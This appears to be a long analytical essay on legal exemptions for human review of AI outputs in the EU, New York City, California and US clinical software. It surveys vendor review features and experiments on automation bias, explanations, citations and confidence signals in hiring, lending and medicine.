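Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated or AI-manipulated. Article 50(4) removes this duty if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio and video that could pass for authentic, have no equivalent exemption for human review.

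For example, a city council might use a language model to summarise a 200-page report on flood risk. If an official reviews the summary and the council takes editorial responsibility for it, the council can publish it without a label. The article does not say whether the official must check every figure against the report or can just read the summary once. *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026) says the exemption requires "substantive" review, but that word isn't in the Act.

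Article 50(4) doesn't require the publisher to keep a record of the review. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content, from December 2025, proposed that publishers relying on the exemption from labelling keep modest documentation, such as who holds editorial responsibility and when they approved the text. A publisher would still want such a record if an authority asked why a text had no label.

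A name and a date prove that someone approved the text, but not that anyone checked the flood figures. It would be more informative to keep the model's draft with the published version and note which sources the official consulted.

Requiring editorial responsibility makes the exemption more than a formality, because an organisation that accepts responsibility has a reason to prevent errors. But the organisation can hold that responsibility itself, so the exemption does not require it to name an editor. Readers can't tell from an unlabelled article whether a person wrote it, a model wrote it and an editor reviewed it carefully, or a model wrote it and the publisher ignored the law.

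### New York City: how much the tool counts

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, that means relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

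If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and the interview 60%, the tool falls outside the law unless the employer also lets the score overrule other conclusions. If the employer reverses the percentages, the law applies. In either case, nobody has to examine the score or understand how the tool calculated it. A person can take the tool outside the law by supplying another factor that counts for at least as much as the score.

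Weights are also hard to determine in a process with several stages. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest-scoring applicants out of 1,000, it has rejected the other 950 on the score alone, even though the interview counts for more in the final choice. On a sensible reading, the law covers the tool at the first stage because the employer relied on nothing else. But the employer judges whether the tool is covered, and it could describe only the final stage of its process.

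*Null Compliance* (2024) covers 391 employers after the law came into force. Its 155 student investigators looked for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs had too little influence on decisions to be covered. The paper concludes that a missing audit can't establish a violation, because employers have so much discretion to decide whether the law covers their system. The low numbers are therefore poor evidence of how many employers broke the law, and they strongly suggest that outsiders can't find out.

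The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later reviewed the department's work. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the department had found one potential violation and the state auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

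The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections should catch more employers that post a defective audit or notice. They will be less effective against employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, unless inspectors ask how those employers use the score and check the answers against their hiring records.

### California: what the reviewer must know, do and be able to change

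The California Privacy Protection Agency has written the most detailed definition of the four. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, businesses that already use the technology for these decisions must notify people before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

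The rules apply if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
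- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who rejects someone after four seconds because of a low score fails the second requirement, even if she is well trained and free to disagree. A loan officer who studies the payslips but needs special permission to depart from the score fails the third. These requirements closely match the tests of information, competence and authority that separate substantive from formal review. The definition sets no minimum review time and doesn't depend on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, though analysing "any other information" must take some time if the file is long.

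An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a key factor. The agency removed that phrase in 2025. As a result, a lender whose officers properly analyse every file can fall outside the rules even if they follow the score in 97 of 100 cases. In the EU, such heavy reliance could make the score itself an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

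Even a business covered by the rules doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses the relevant information and can change the decision. The notice and access duties remain, so the person at least learns that the technology exists. A business that claims human involvement in the original decision owes none of these notices under the automated-decision rules, so a rejected applicant would have little reason to suspect that the claim was false. The agency and the state's attorney general can investigate, but neither has to approve the claim in advance.

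### Intention, powers or conduct

| Rule | Human role that qualifies | What the exemption depends on | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3), patterns | Proper review before a completed assessment changes | The vendor's intention, as its documents and marketing show it | The vendor, then a market surveillance authority |
| Article 50(4) | Review or editorial control, with someone responsible for publication | What the reviewer does, but without a standard of thoroughness | The publisher, then a market surveillance authority |
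| Local Law 144 | Supplying factors that the score does not outweigh or overrule | How the employer uses the score | The employer, then the city |
| California | Interpreting and analysing the output, with authority to change the decision | The reviewer's knowledge, powers and conduct | The business, then the agency or attorney general |

Article 50(4) is the easiest rule to satisfy with a token review. One person reads and approves the text, the organisation accepts responsibility for it, and an authority has little basis in the wording to object that the reading was too quick. An employer in New York may need to do even less. It can write a policy that gives the score 49% of the weight, and nobody outside the company will see whether managers follow it.

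The California definition is much harder to meet with a click, because it requires analysis, and a click is not analysis or evidence of it. But a business could still train its reviewers, give them full authority on paper and then assign each of them 800 files a day. To show that the reviewers had not analysed the files, an investigator would need records of what they opened and how long they spent on it.

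A nominal reviewer is least useful for claiming the exemption under Article 6(3), because the software must perform a limited task with or without a reviewer. The weak point is how the vendor describes that task. For example, a vendor might call a recommendation "supplementary information" and hope that no authority requests the assessment. But the vendor's claim to the exemption at least appears in a database, whereas a New York employer or a California business can claim its exemption without telling anyone.

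### The case for these exemptions

Exemptions keep strict rules from applying to tools that don't need them. A program that finds duplicate pages in visa applications falls within a sensitive area, but its vendor shouldn't have to build every oversight feature Article 14 requires. The European Commission defends the exemption in Article 6(3) as a way to keep classification proportionate in individual cases. Without it, small vendors might abandon useful clerical tools, and authorities would have more files to inspect and less time for the systems that rank people.

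Exemptions for human review can also reward companies for keeping people in charge. A lender whose officers study every file already pays for their time. If it also had to provide the same notices and opt-outs as a lender that refuses people automatically, it would have less reason to employ them. This argument is fairly convincing under California's definition, because a business must conduct something close to a real review to earn the exemption.

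The argument is weaker where the reviewer doesn't address the problem behind the rule. Local Law 144 exists to reveal race and gender bias in hiring tools. If a tool scores women five points too low on average and counts for 40% of the decision, some women will still miss out on jobs, and an interviewer who sees only the final score can't detect the bias. An audit would be just as informative as if the tool counted for 60%. Article 50(4) is a mixed case. An editor can correct false statements, which may matter more to readers than a label, but readers who want to know whether a machine wrote the text can't learn that from the editor's approval.

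## What have vendors built, and how much of it is due to the law?

Software for recruitment, credit scoring and clinical decisions now contains many of the review features that these laws call for, but that doesn't prove vendors added them because of the laws. Doctors want to see the source of a drug dose regardless of the FDA's position, and an employer that fears a discrimination claim will keep records even without an oversight mandate.

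Four signs suggest that a law caused a feature, though each can mislead.

- Timing: the feature appears soon after a rule or judgment. But many of these products use language models that only recently became good enough, so they would be newer than the GDPR and the 2016 US statute in any case.
- Wording: the vendor borrows phrases from the statute. This shows that somebody at the company read the law, but the law may have changed only the description of a feature that already existed.
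- Availability: the feature exists only where the law applies. This would be the best evidence, since recruiters and doctors elsewhere have much the same needs. Its absence proves little, because selling one version everywhere is often cheaper.
- The vendor's own explanation: the company names the law as its reason. Companies have motives here too. "Our customers asked for it" sounds better than "our lawyers insisted", while a start-up may advertise compliance that no authority has checked.

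### Recruitment software

The three recruitment vendors described earlier differ in how hard they make it to override the software. With Hirona's fainter buttons and logged reasons, overriding takes more effort than agreeing. Greenhouse lets employers set the rules on overrides, so overriding can be easy at one company and hard at another. Ashby's "verify and reject" batches make rejection the expected result.

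All three vendors offer these features a year before the AI Act's recruitment duties begin. They may be preparing early, but they may also be responding to the GDPR, which already applied, or to New York's bias-audit law, which has been enforced since 2023. The word "override" doesn't settle the question, because it appears in Article 14 and also in the manuals of many unrelated products. Availability is also a poor guide to the law's effect when each customer chooses its own settings, since employers in Munich and Ohio could run the same product with very different controls.

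Other explanations account for most of the features at least as well as the law does. Ashby gives a commercial reason for its batches, saying they help with a large volume of applications. Greenhouse's exportable record of each match would help an employer defend against a discrimination claim under laws much older than AI screening.

Greenhouse's manual-review label for applicants who opt out of AI processing is the feature most likely to have a legal cause. Recruiters who want to get through applications faster would not ask for it, so legal duties, or the fear of them, explain it better than product quality does. Hirona's faint buttons are hard to attribute to any law. Article 14 gives vendors no reason to make disagreement less visible, but customers who want to clear the queue give them one.

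### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, the company at the centre of the 2023 judgment on credit scores, introduced a new score in 2026. The score uses twelve of about 250 possible criteria and awards up to 999 points, according to BIIA, a trade association for business-information companies. The criteria include the age of the applicant's oldest credit card and any declined payments, according to IamExpat's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*. Consumers can add up the points themselves. PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA has published how much each criterion counts and whether it raises or lowers the score, and that the company calls this "the world's first fully transparent score".

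This helps the applicant more than the loan officer. SCHUFA supplies the score, but the bank's software determines what else the officer sees, what happens if she does nothing, and how much work it takes to lend to somebody with a low score. But if a declined payment turns out to be the bank's mistake, she can use the published points to estimate how much it lowered the applicant's score.

A bank can follow a transparent score just as mechanically as an opaque one. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advises lenders to document how much weight they gave the score and other criteria. A software vendor could easily add a field for this, but a loan officer could enter "score 40%, other factors 60%" on every file and never depart from the score.

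The timing suggests that the law had some influence. SCHUFA announced the new score in April 2025, sixteen months after the judgment on its old one and two months after the Court of Justice ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Two months is too short to redesign a national credit score, so the Austrian case probably didn't start the project. The 2023 judgment could have, but BIIA reports that SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began making its methods more transparent before that judgment, about five years before the new score. Legal pressure already existed then, since the case number in Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* shows that the dispute reached the Court in 2021.

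SCHUFA also had other reasons for the redesign. Consumer advocates had criticised it for years, and it sells subscriptions to the people it scores. BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* reports that SCHUFA and a subsidiary had 700,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, 83,000 more than before. Subscribers pay partly for a daily updated score, and people have more reason to follow a score they understand. Where the redesign is available doesn't help separate the law's effect from these other reasons, because the GDPR covers everyone SCHUFA scores in Germany. The law probably made the redesign more urgent and more thorough, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause.

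The redesign then affected how a German court applied the law. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a case in which a consumer demanded a detailed explanation of a SCHUFA score. The judges saw no plausible reason for secrecy when SCHUFA had already promised full transparency for future scores. That promise weakened SCHUFA's defence of the old score, and other vendors' lawyers may well advise them to promise less.

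vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints about the new score from people whose rating dropped from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient", although nothing had changed in their finances. One person in Bavaria called the drop neither transparent nor justified. People with a worse rating are more likely to complain, so the complaints can't show how common the problem is. Publishing the points lets people see how SCHUFA reached their total, but not why the new formula rates them lower than the old one did.

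### Clinical decision support

The most obvious borrowing from a statute is in clinical software. ARKA sells decision support for doctors, focused on whether a scan is appropriate when they order it. The company says it designed the product to meet all four of the FDA's criteria for software that isn't a medical device. It bases every recommendation on a guideline or peer-reviewed source, "with the basis available for independent review", so it presents its citations as the way to satisfy Criterion 4. ARKA's page still refers to the FDA's 2022 guidance, which the agency replaced in January 2026.

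Glass Health, whose software drafts diagnoses and treatment plans, borrows wording from Criterion 1 instead. It tells users that the core features are not for "acquiring, processing, or analyzing medical images", or for the signals and patterns that the statute also excludes. Here the law seems to have shaped what the product leaves out, which doesn't give doctors any more help reviewing a draft.

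The big medical publishers sell tools that answer questions from their own reference works. Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI gives doctors answers with in-text citations that expand to show the cited passage, according to *ClinicalKey AI*, a model card in the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) public registry. EBSCO's Dyna AI shows source information beside the answer, according to CHAI's *Dyna AI for DynaMed/DynaMedex*. Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate Expert AI is the most elaborate of the three. The company's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers* describes a list of assumptions, a side panel with the rationale, and prompts to add missing context, such as whether the patient is in intensive care. At launch, Wolters Kluwer (2025) promised one-click access to the assumptions, source and rationale.

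A reference tool that only answers questions gives the doctor nothing to accept or override. The doctor reads the answer, then acts elsewhere, usually in the patient's record. The easiest course is to act on the answer without opening the citations. The vendor also learns little about what the doctor did next. ClinicalKey AI has no access to patient records, so Elsevier can collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but can't log whether the doctor prescribed what the tool suggested.

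OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a tool that answers clinical questions and drafts referral letters and requests for insurers' approval. For the letters and requests, the doctor starts with a finished text and has to rewrite it if they disagree. For clinical questions, OpenAI supplies citations with titles, journals, authors and dates.

| Tool | Wording closest to Criterion 4 | Where the vendor offers it | Purpose or reason the vendor gives |
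|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalKey AI | The clinician reviews the citations and "applies professional judgment" | Worldwide | Quick, evidence-based answers |
| Dyna AI | "reviewing cited sources as needed" | Worldwide, except the EU | Faster access to vetted information, with visible sources |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinicians "quickly review recommendations, and then decide" | Selected markets | Customers' needs |
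| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Clinicians "should independently verify information as appropriate" | The US, for verified clinicians | Support for clinical work at the time of care |

OpenAI's phrase "independently verify" comes closest to the statute's "independently review the basis", as the FDA quotes it. OpenAI also checks each user's licence, which fits the condition in Criterion 3 that users be health professionals. But the continuing-education credits it offers are also a good reason to verify licences, and it plans to expand to more countries, so the US may just be where it chose to start.

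Two of the other tools are offered differently by region, which more strongly suggests that the law influenced them. Wolters Kluwer calls UpToDate Expert AI a decision-support tool in the US and some other places, and "reference-only" elsewhere. Differences in the law probably explain the label, since doctors' needs don't change at a border in that way. EBSCO doesn't offer Dyna AI in the EU and gives no reason on the card. If the law is the reason, it kept the whole product out of the EU, including its citations.

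Elsevier excludes emergency triage and time-critical decisions, as a vendor following the FDA's view of Criterion 4 would, but it gives a different reason. It rules out decisions "where latency is unacceptable", meaning the answer might arrive too late, whereas the FDA worries that the doctor won't have time to check it. EBSCO lists "all ages, demographics, and clinical scenarios" for Dyna AI and excludes only direct use by patients and the public. If both vendors had written their cards to follow the FDA's guidance, the cards would probably be more alike.

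Vendors' ordinary interest in making a good product explains the citations fairly well. Medical reference works cited their sources long before Criterion 4 existed, and doctors have even more reason to want sources when a language model may have made something up. Wolters Kluwer (2025) called the provenance of AI answers "a clinical imperative". The company has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a well-sourced database, but the claim is also true.

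Customers can also insist on sources. Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, says its assistant, Ask, takes them from question to summary to source in a single click. It also reports that more than 140 health systems have approved and adopted its AI suite after review by their privacy and AI governance committees. A committee that refuses to buy a tool without citations probably influences the vendor more than a criterion the vendor applies to itself. The law explains ARKA's description and Glass Health's exclusions much better than it explains why clinical tools cite sources at all.

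### Have vendors added automation where the rules loosened?

If vendors built review features because of the law, some of those features should disappear when the law is relaxed. Vendors have had two opportunities to remove them in 2026, when the FDA relaxed its treatment of single recommendations and when the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

No clear case has emerged in these three markets of a vendor removing a review step or adding automation in response to either change. ClinicalKey AI's card gives a release date of 1 March 2026, less than two months after the FDA's new guidance, but this timing is weak evidence that the guidance prompted the release. Dyna AI, whose card gives January 2025, and UpToDate Expert AI, which launched in September 2025, already offered similar answers under the older, stricter guidance.

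The FDA's change was also narrower than it first appears, and two details give vendors no encouragement to automate more. The National Law Review points out that the agency added language about considering the level of automation under Criterion 4. One passage still suggests, perhaps by mistake, that urgent software fails Criterion 3.

The EU's delay could have led vendors to postpone oversight features without anyone outside the companies knowing. For example, a recruitment vendor that had planned a proper override for August 2026 might have moved the work to 2027, and its customers wouldn't notice because they never had the feature.

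### How companies understand their duties

Vendors' pages describe their finished products but don't show what people inside AI companies thought the law required. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about what makes AI trustworthy. Seven worked for companies that sell software as an online service. Five of the 15 were confused about the specific impact of the AI Act, and eleven said AI-specific standards were lacking.

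Most of them wanted people to have a larger role. Eight thought that AI systems had too few humans in the loop, and eight wanted human checks at certain points. One compared these checks to the thresholds at which a pilot must take over from the autopilot. Thirteen said that people need to be able to understand a model's decisions, and thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Two warned that human reviewers could add biases of their own.

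Ten participants said they had to trust other companies' compliance blindly. One expected their organisation's tools to prevent them from doing anything non-compliant, but the tools didn't always do so. Relying on the tools in this way is risky because the law gives vendors and deployers separate duties. An employer that believes the software enforces the rules has less reason to check whether its recruiters have enough time.

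The interviews are weak evidence about product design. McCormack and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers or user-experience researchers, so they mostly heard from people who govern, sell, secure or support AI systems. They asked about broad principles of trustworthy AI, and the answers can't show how vendors interpret a word like "effectively" in Article 14. The answers are consistent with the ICO's finding that some employers misjudged the legal status of their own recruitment tools, though neither sample is representative of its market.

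### Who decides, according to the contract

Vendors design the review screen, but deployers set the workload and incentives of the people who use it. A hospital decides whether a doctor sees 15 patients a day or 25, even if the vendor has put every citation one click away. An employer that can't redesign its supplier's approve button can still stop ranking recruiters by how many applications they close.

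Contracts and product terms also leave the final decision to the customer or the individual professional. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search tool for doctors, says in its terms that the service is for education and information and isn't a substitute for a professional's clinical judgment. OpenAI tells clinicians that they remain responsible for all care decisions.

In its *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions*, which also cover Dyna AI, EBSCO expects doctors to "rely on their own discretion and judgment". It says that licensed medical professionals have reviewed the information on its websites, "except for Output that may be generated for you". The doctor may therefore be the first person to check a particular AI answer.

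Fear of liability is enough to explain such clauses, and they would probably exist without any oversight law. They also happen to support a claim to be exempt under Criterion 4. Writing one takes a vendor almost no effort, while a better warning about missing data takes months of design and testing. The clause has some value, since a doctor carries professional responsibility and should know it, but it gives her no more time or information.

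Vendors still have good commercial reasons to improve their answers, because doctors stop using a tool that is often wrong and can easily find a competitor. Doximity has developed PeerCheck, which adds physician review to AI-generated answers, and sees trust and safety as a way to stand out, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity inks partnerships with Aledade, Photon as it ramps up AI spending*. This review could catch errors before they reach anyone, which may well do more good than showing another link.

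Vendors have much less incentive to help users catch the remaining errors. A hospital committee can see in a demonstration that the citations work, but it can't see whether tired doctors will open them in daily use. Features that slow doctors down, such as hiding the answer until they have entered their own, are hard to sell to customers who want speed. A vendor whose contract makes the customer responsible for the decision also has little to gain from measuring how often users check the sources, and it might find that they almost never do.

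## Do review features help people catch the system's mistakes?

Unlike most banks and employers, researchers running an experiment know which outputs are wrong, because they choose the cases and often plant the errors. They can therefore count how often people reject wrong outputs and how often people reject correct ones. Both counts matter because a feature that makes people more suspicious may also lead them to reject correct outputs.

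### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested human oversight in hiring and lending, two of the AI Act's high-risk uses. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

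The participants had better review features than many products offer. The screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so they could see that the generic model had marked an applicant down for being a woman. Although the researchers also told them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate, they followed it just as often as other participants followed the fair model.

Participants who worked without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model did not, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

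Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust automated advice, and found that people overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have thought these reviewers very independent, but the generic model still shifted their decisions against women.

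The experiment paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task, such as adding up numbers, not for being fair. The generic model was also the more accurate of the two, so participants could expect to earn more by following it. Real recruiters face a similar conflict, though. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override an output but doesn't specify when they should.

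### Clinicians given wrong advice

A diagnosis is easier to mark as right or wrong than a hiring decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so they did much better when the suggestion was wrong but still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

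Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

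That average includes the three cases in which both groups had good advice, so the drop on the other three was probably larger. Every group had AI and training, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without AI, or how much the training had helped them.

In one study, forty clinicians each read 200 knee MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, to judge whether a ligament had ruptured. The two readings were at least two weeks apart and in random order. Clinicians made 290 mistakes with AI, and in 132 of them (45.5%) the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this result as a failure of the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for.

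Automation bias accounts for a large share of the remaining mistakes partly because the AI eliminated so many others. Accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, so total mistakes fell from about 1,020 to 290. The AI corrected 833 wrong diagnoses and caused 132.

The study's table of outcomes can also be used to estimate directly how often clinicians caught the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings. On those scans, clinicians reached the right answer about 77% of the time alone, but about 67% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong diagnosis.

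### Explanations and citations

Several of the laws assume that people can judge an output better if they can see the reasons for it. An early test used AI that was systematically wrong. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues found that biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from its unaided level to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

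Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4 (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*).

| Output | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
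|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points higher (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points higher (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. In the last column, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The radiologists may have accepted more of the correct diagnoses because of the reasoning, and the model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions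 were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

The list of five did worst, although it resembles how doctors normally consider alternatives and the FDA reads Criterion 3 as favouring software that offers several options. Perhaps a ranked list with reasons gives the impression that somebody has already weighed the alternatives. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual scans could account for much of the difference.

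Citations are the feature closest to the FDA's Criterion 4. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a question-answering tool for dermatology. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer with its sources. They had to judge whether each source supported the answer before they could keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

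The sources influenced both kinds of change. The first row below covers questions that the doctor had answered wrongly and CORA correctly, and the second covers the reverse.

| | Doctor judged that a source supported CORA | Doctor judged that no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor kept their own correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

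Doctors had good reason to trust supported answers, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. The citations also helped doctors reject unsupported errors. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign the support, so these 23 cases may have involved harder questions.

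This result is a problem for Criterion 4. The doctors looked at the basis of the recommendation, as the FDA hopes they will and as the study required, and most of those who found support for a wrong answer accepted it. A vendor could still have this problem even if every doctor opened every citation. The remedy would have to be better sources, or a warning that a passage concerns different patients or leaves out a contrary study.

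Earlier research helps explain the mixed results. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it shows that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A loan officer can check an explanation such as "two missed payments" against the payment history in seconds, but a recruiter who reads that an applicant "shows limited leadership potential" has to assess the whole application to check it, so the explanation saves no effort. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing which job applicants to consider, the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people verified the AI's output.

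Practice alone may not teach people to ignore an algorithm's bad advice. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers who favour compulsory tests of human oversight describe an experiment in which people used an algorithm over several rounds. Participants didn't learn to disregard its poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how it worked.

### Confidence scores and warnings

The knee study gave clinicians a confidence score, a colour to make low scores stand out, and examples of correct and incorrect diagnoses. The researchers also told them beforehand not to rely completely on the AI, particularly when its confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often in a range where the screen showed a confidence of only 25%. The average reading took 9.4 seconds with the AI and 14.0 seconds without it. Every clinician had the score and the warning, so the study can't show how many errors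 these prevented.

The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. They knew that it made mistakes but thought they had spotted them. This is a problem for the "AI can make mistakes" banner, because people can agree with it and still believe that it applies to somebody else. People still followed bad advice after the warning about discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment and after the 20-hour course in Pakistan, which were both much more thorough than a banner.

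A more specific signal did better in a second trial with AI-trained doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers again planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone. The others also saw its accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated the rating and traffic light by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

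Unlike an ordinary confidence score, the traffic light came from other models. A model that is confidently wrong will give its own mistake a high score, but a different model may not make the same mistake. The published summary reports only the overall score, so it doesn't show how many planted errors the doctors caught, how much correct advice they rejected, how long they took, or how much of the effect came from the traffic light rather than the general accuracy figure. For a vendor, though, the traffic light is the most promising simple addition to a screen, because it requires no extra step from the user.

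Software could also withhold its output when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated the effect of withholding the software's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans, where its output fell in an uncertain middle range. The number of misled diagnoses would have dropped from 132 to 77, but clinicians would have lost 27 of the 833 corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen less, from 290 to 265. The researchers calculated this from the same clinicians' earlier answers, and nobody repeated the experiment with the diagnoses hidden.

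Withholding outputs also depends on having a competent person to take over. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation of the same idea, withholding outputs helped when the person was better than the model, but showing all of them gave better results when the model was better.

### Deciding first, waiting and writing reasons

Some designs are meant to make people think before they accept an output. A loan officer might have to enter a decision before seeing the score, wait half a minute before the "approve" button works, or write down a reason. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such measures reduce over-reliance, and gives the example of having people decide before they see the system's output.

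In a 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether doctors did better seeing an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. They gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that set out where its analysis and the doctor's differed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

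Answering first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds otherwise. The difference was not statistically significant until the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds. The trial was also too small to detect differences of less than about 10 points in overall scores.

The trial doesn't settle whether deciding first helps people catch errors, because the researchers planted none. The AI was usually right, so any design that led doctors to accept more of its advice would tend to raise their scores. Answering first seems to give limited protection. In 8% of the cases where doctors answered first, their score on the diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the AI's analysis. The dermatologists who used CORA also recorded their own answers first, but still abandoned some correct ones.

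Everett and colleagues also checked, in a sample of 58 cases, whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the doctor did. When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's diagnoses along with the case, and they seem to have influenced its analysis. A vendor can avoid this fairly easily by generating the AI's analysis before giving the model the reviewer's answer.

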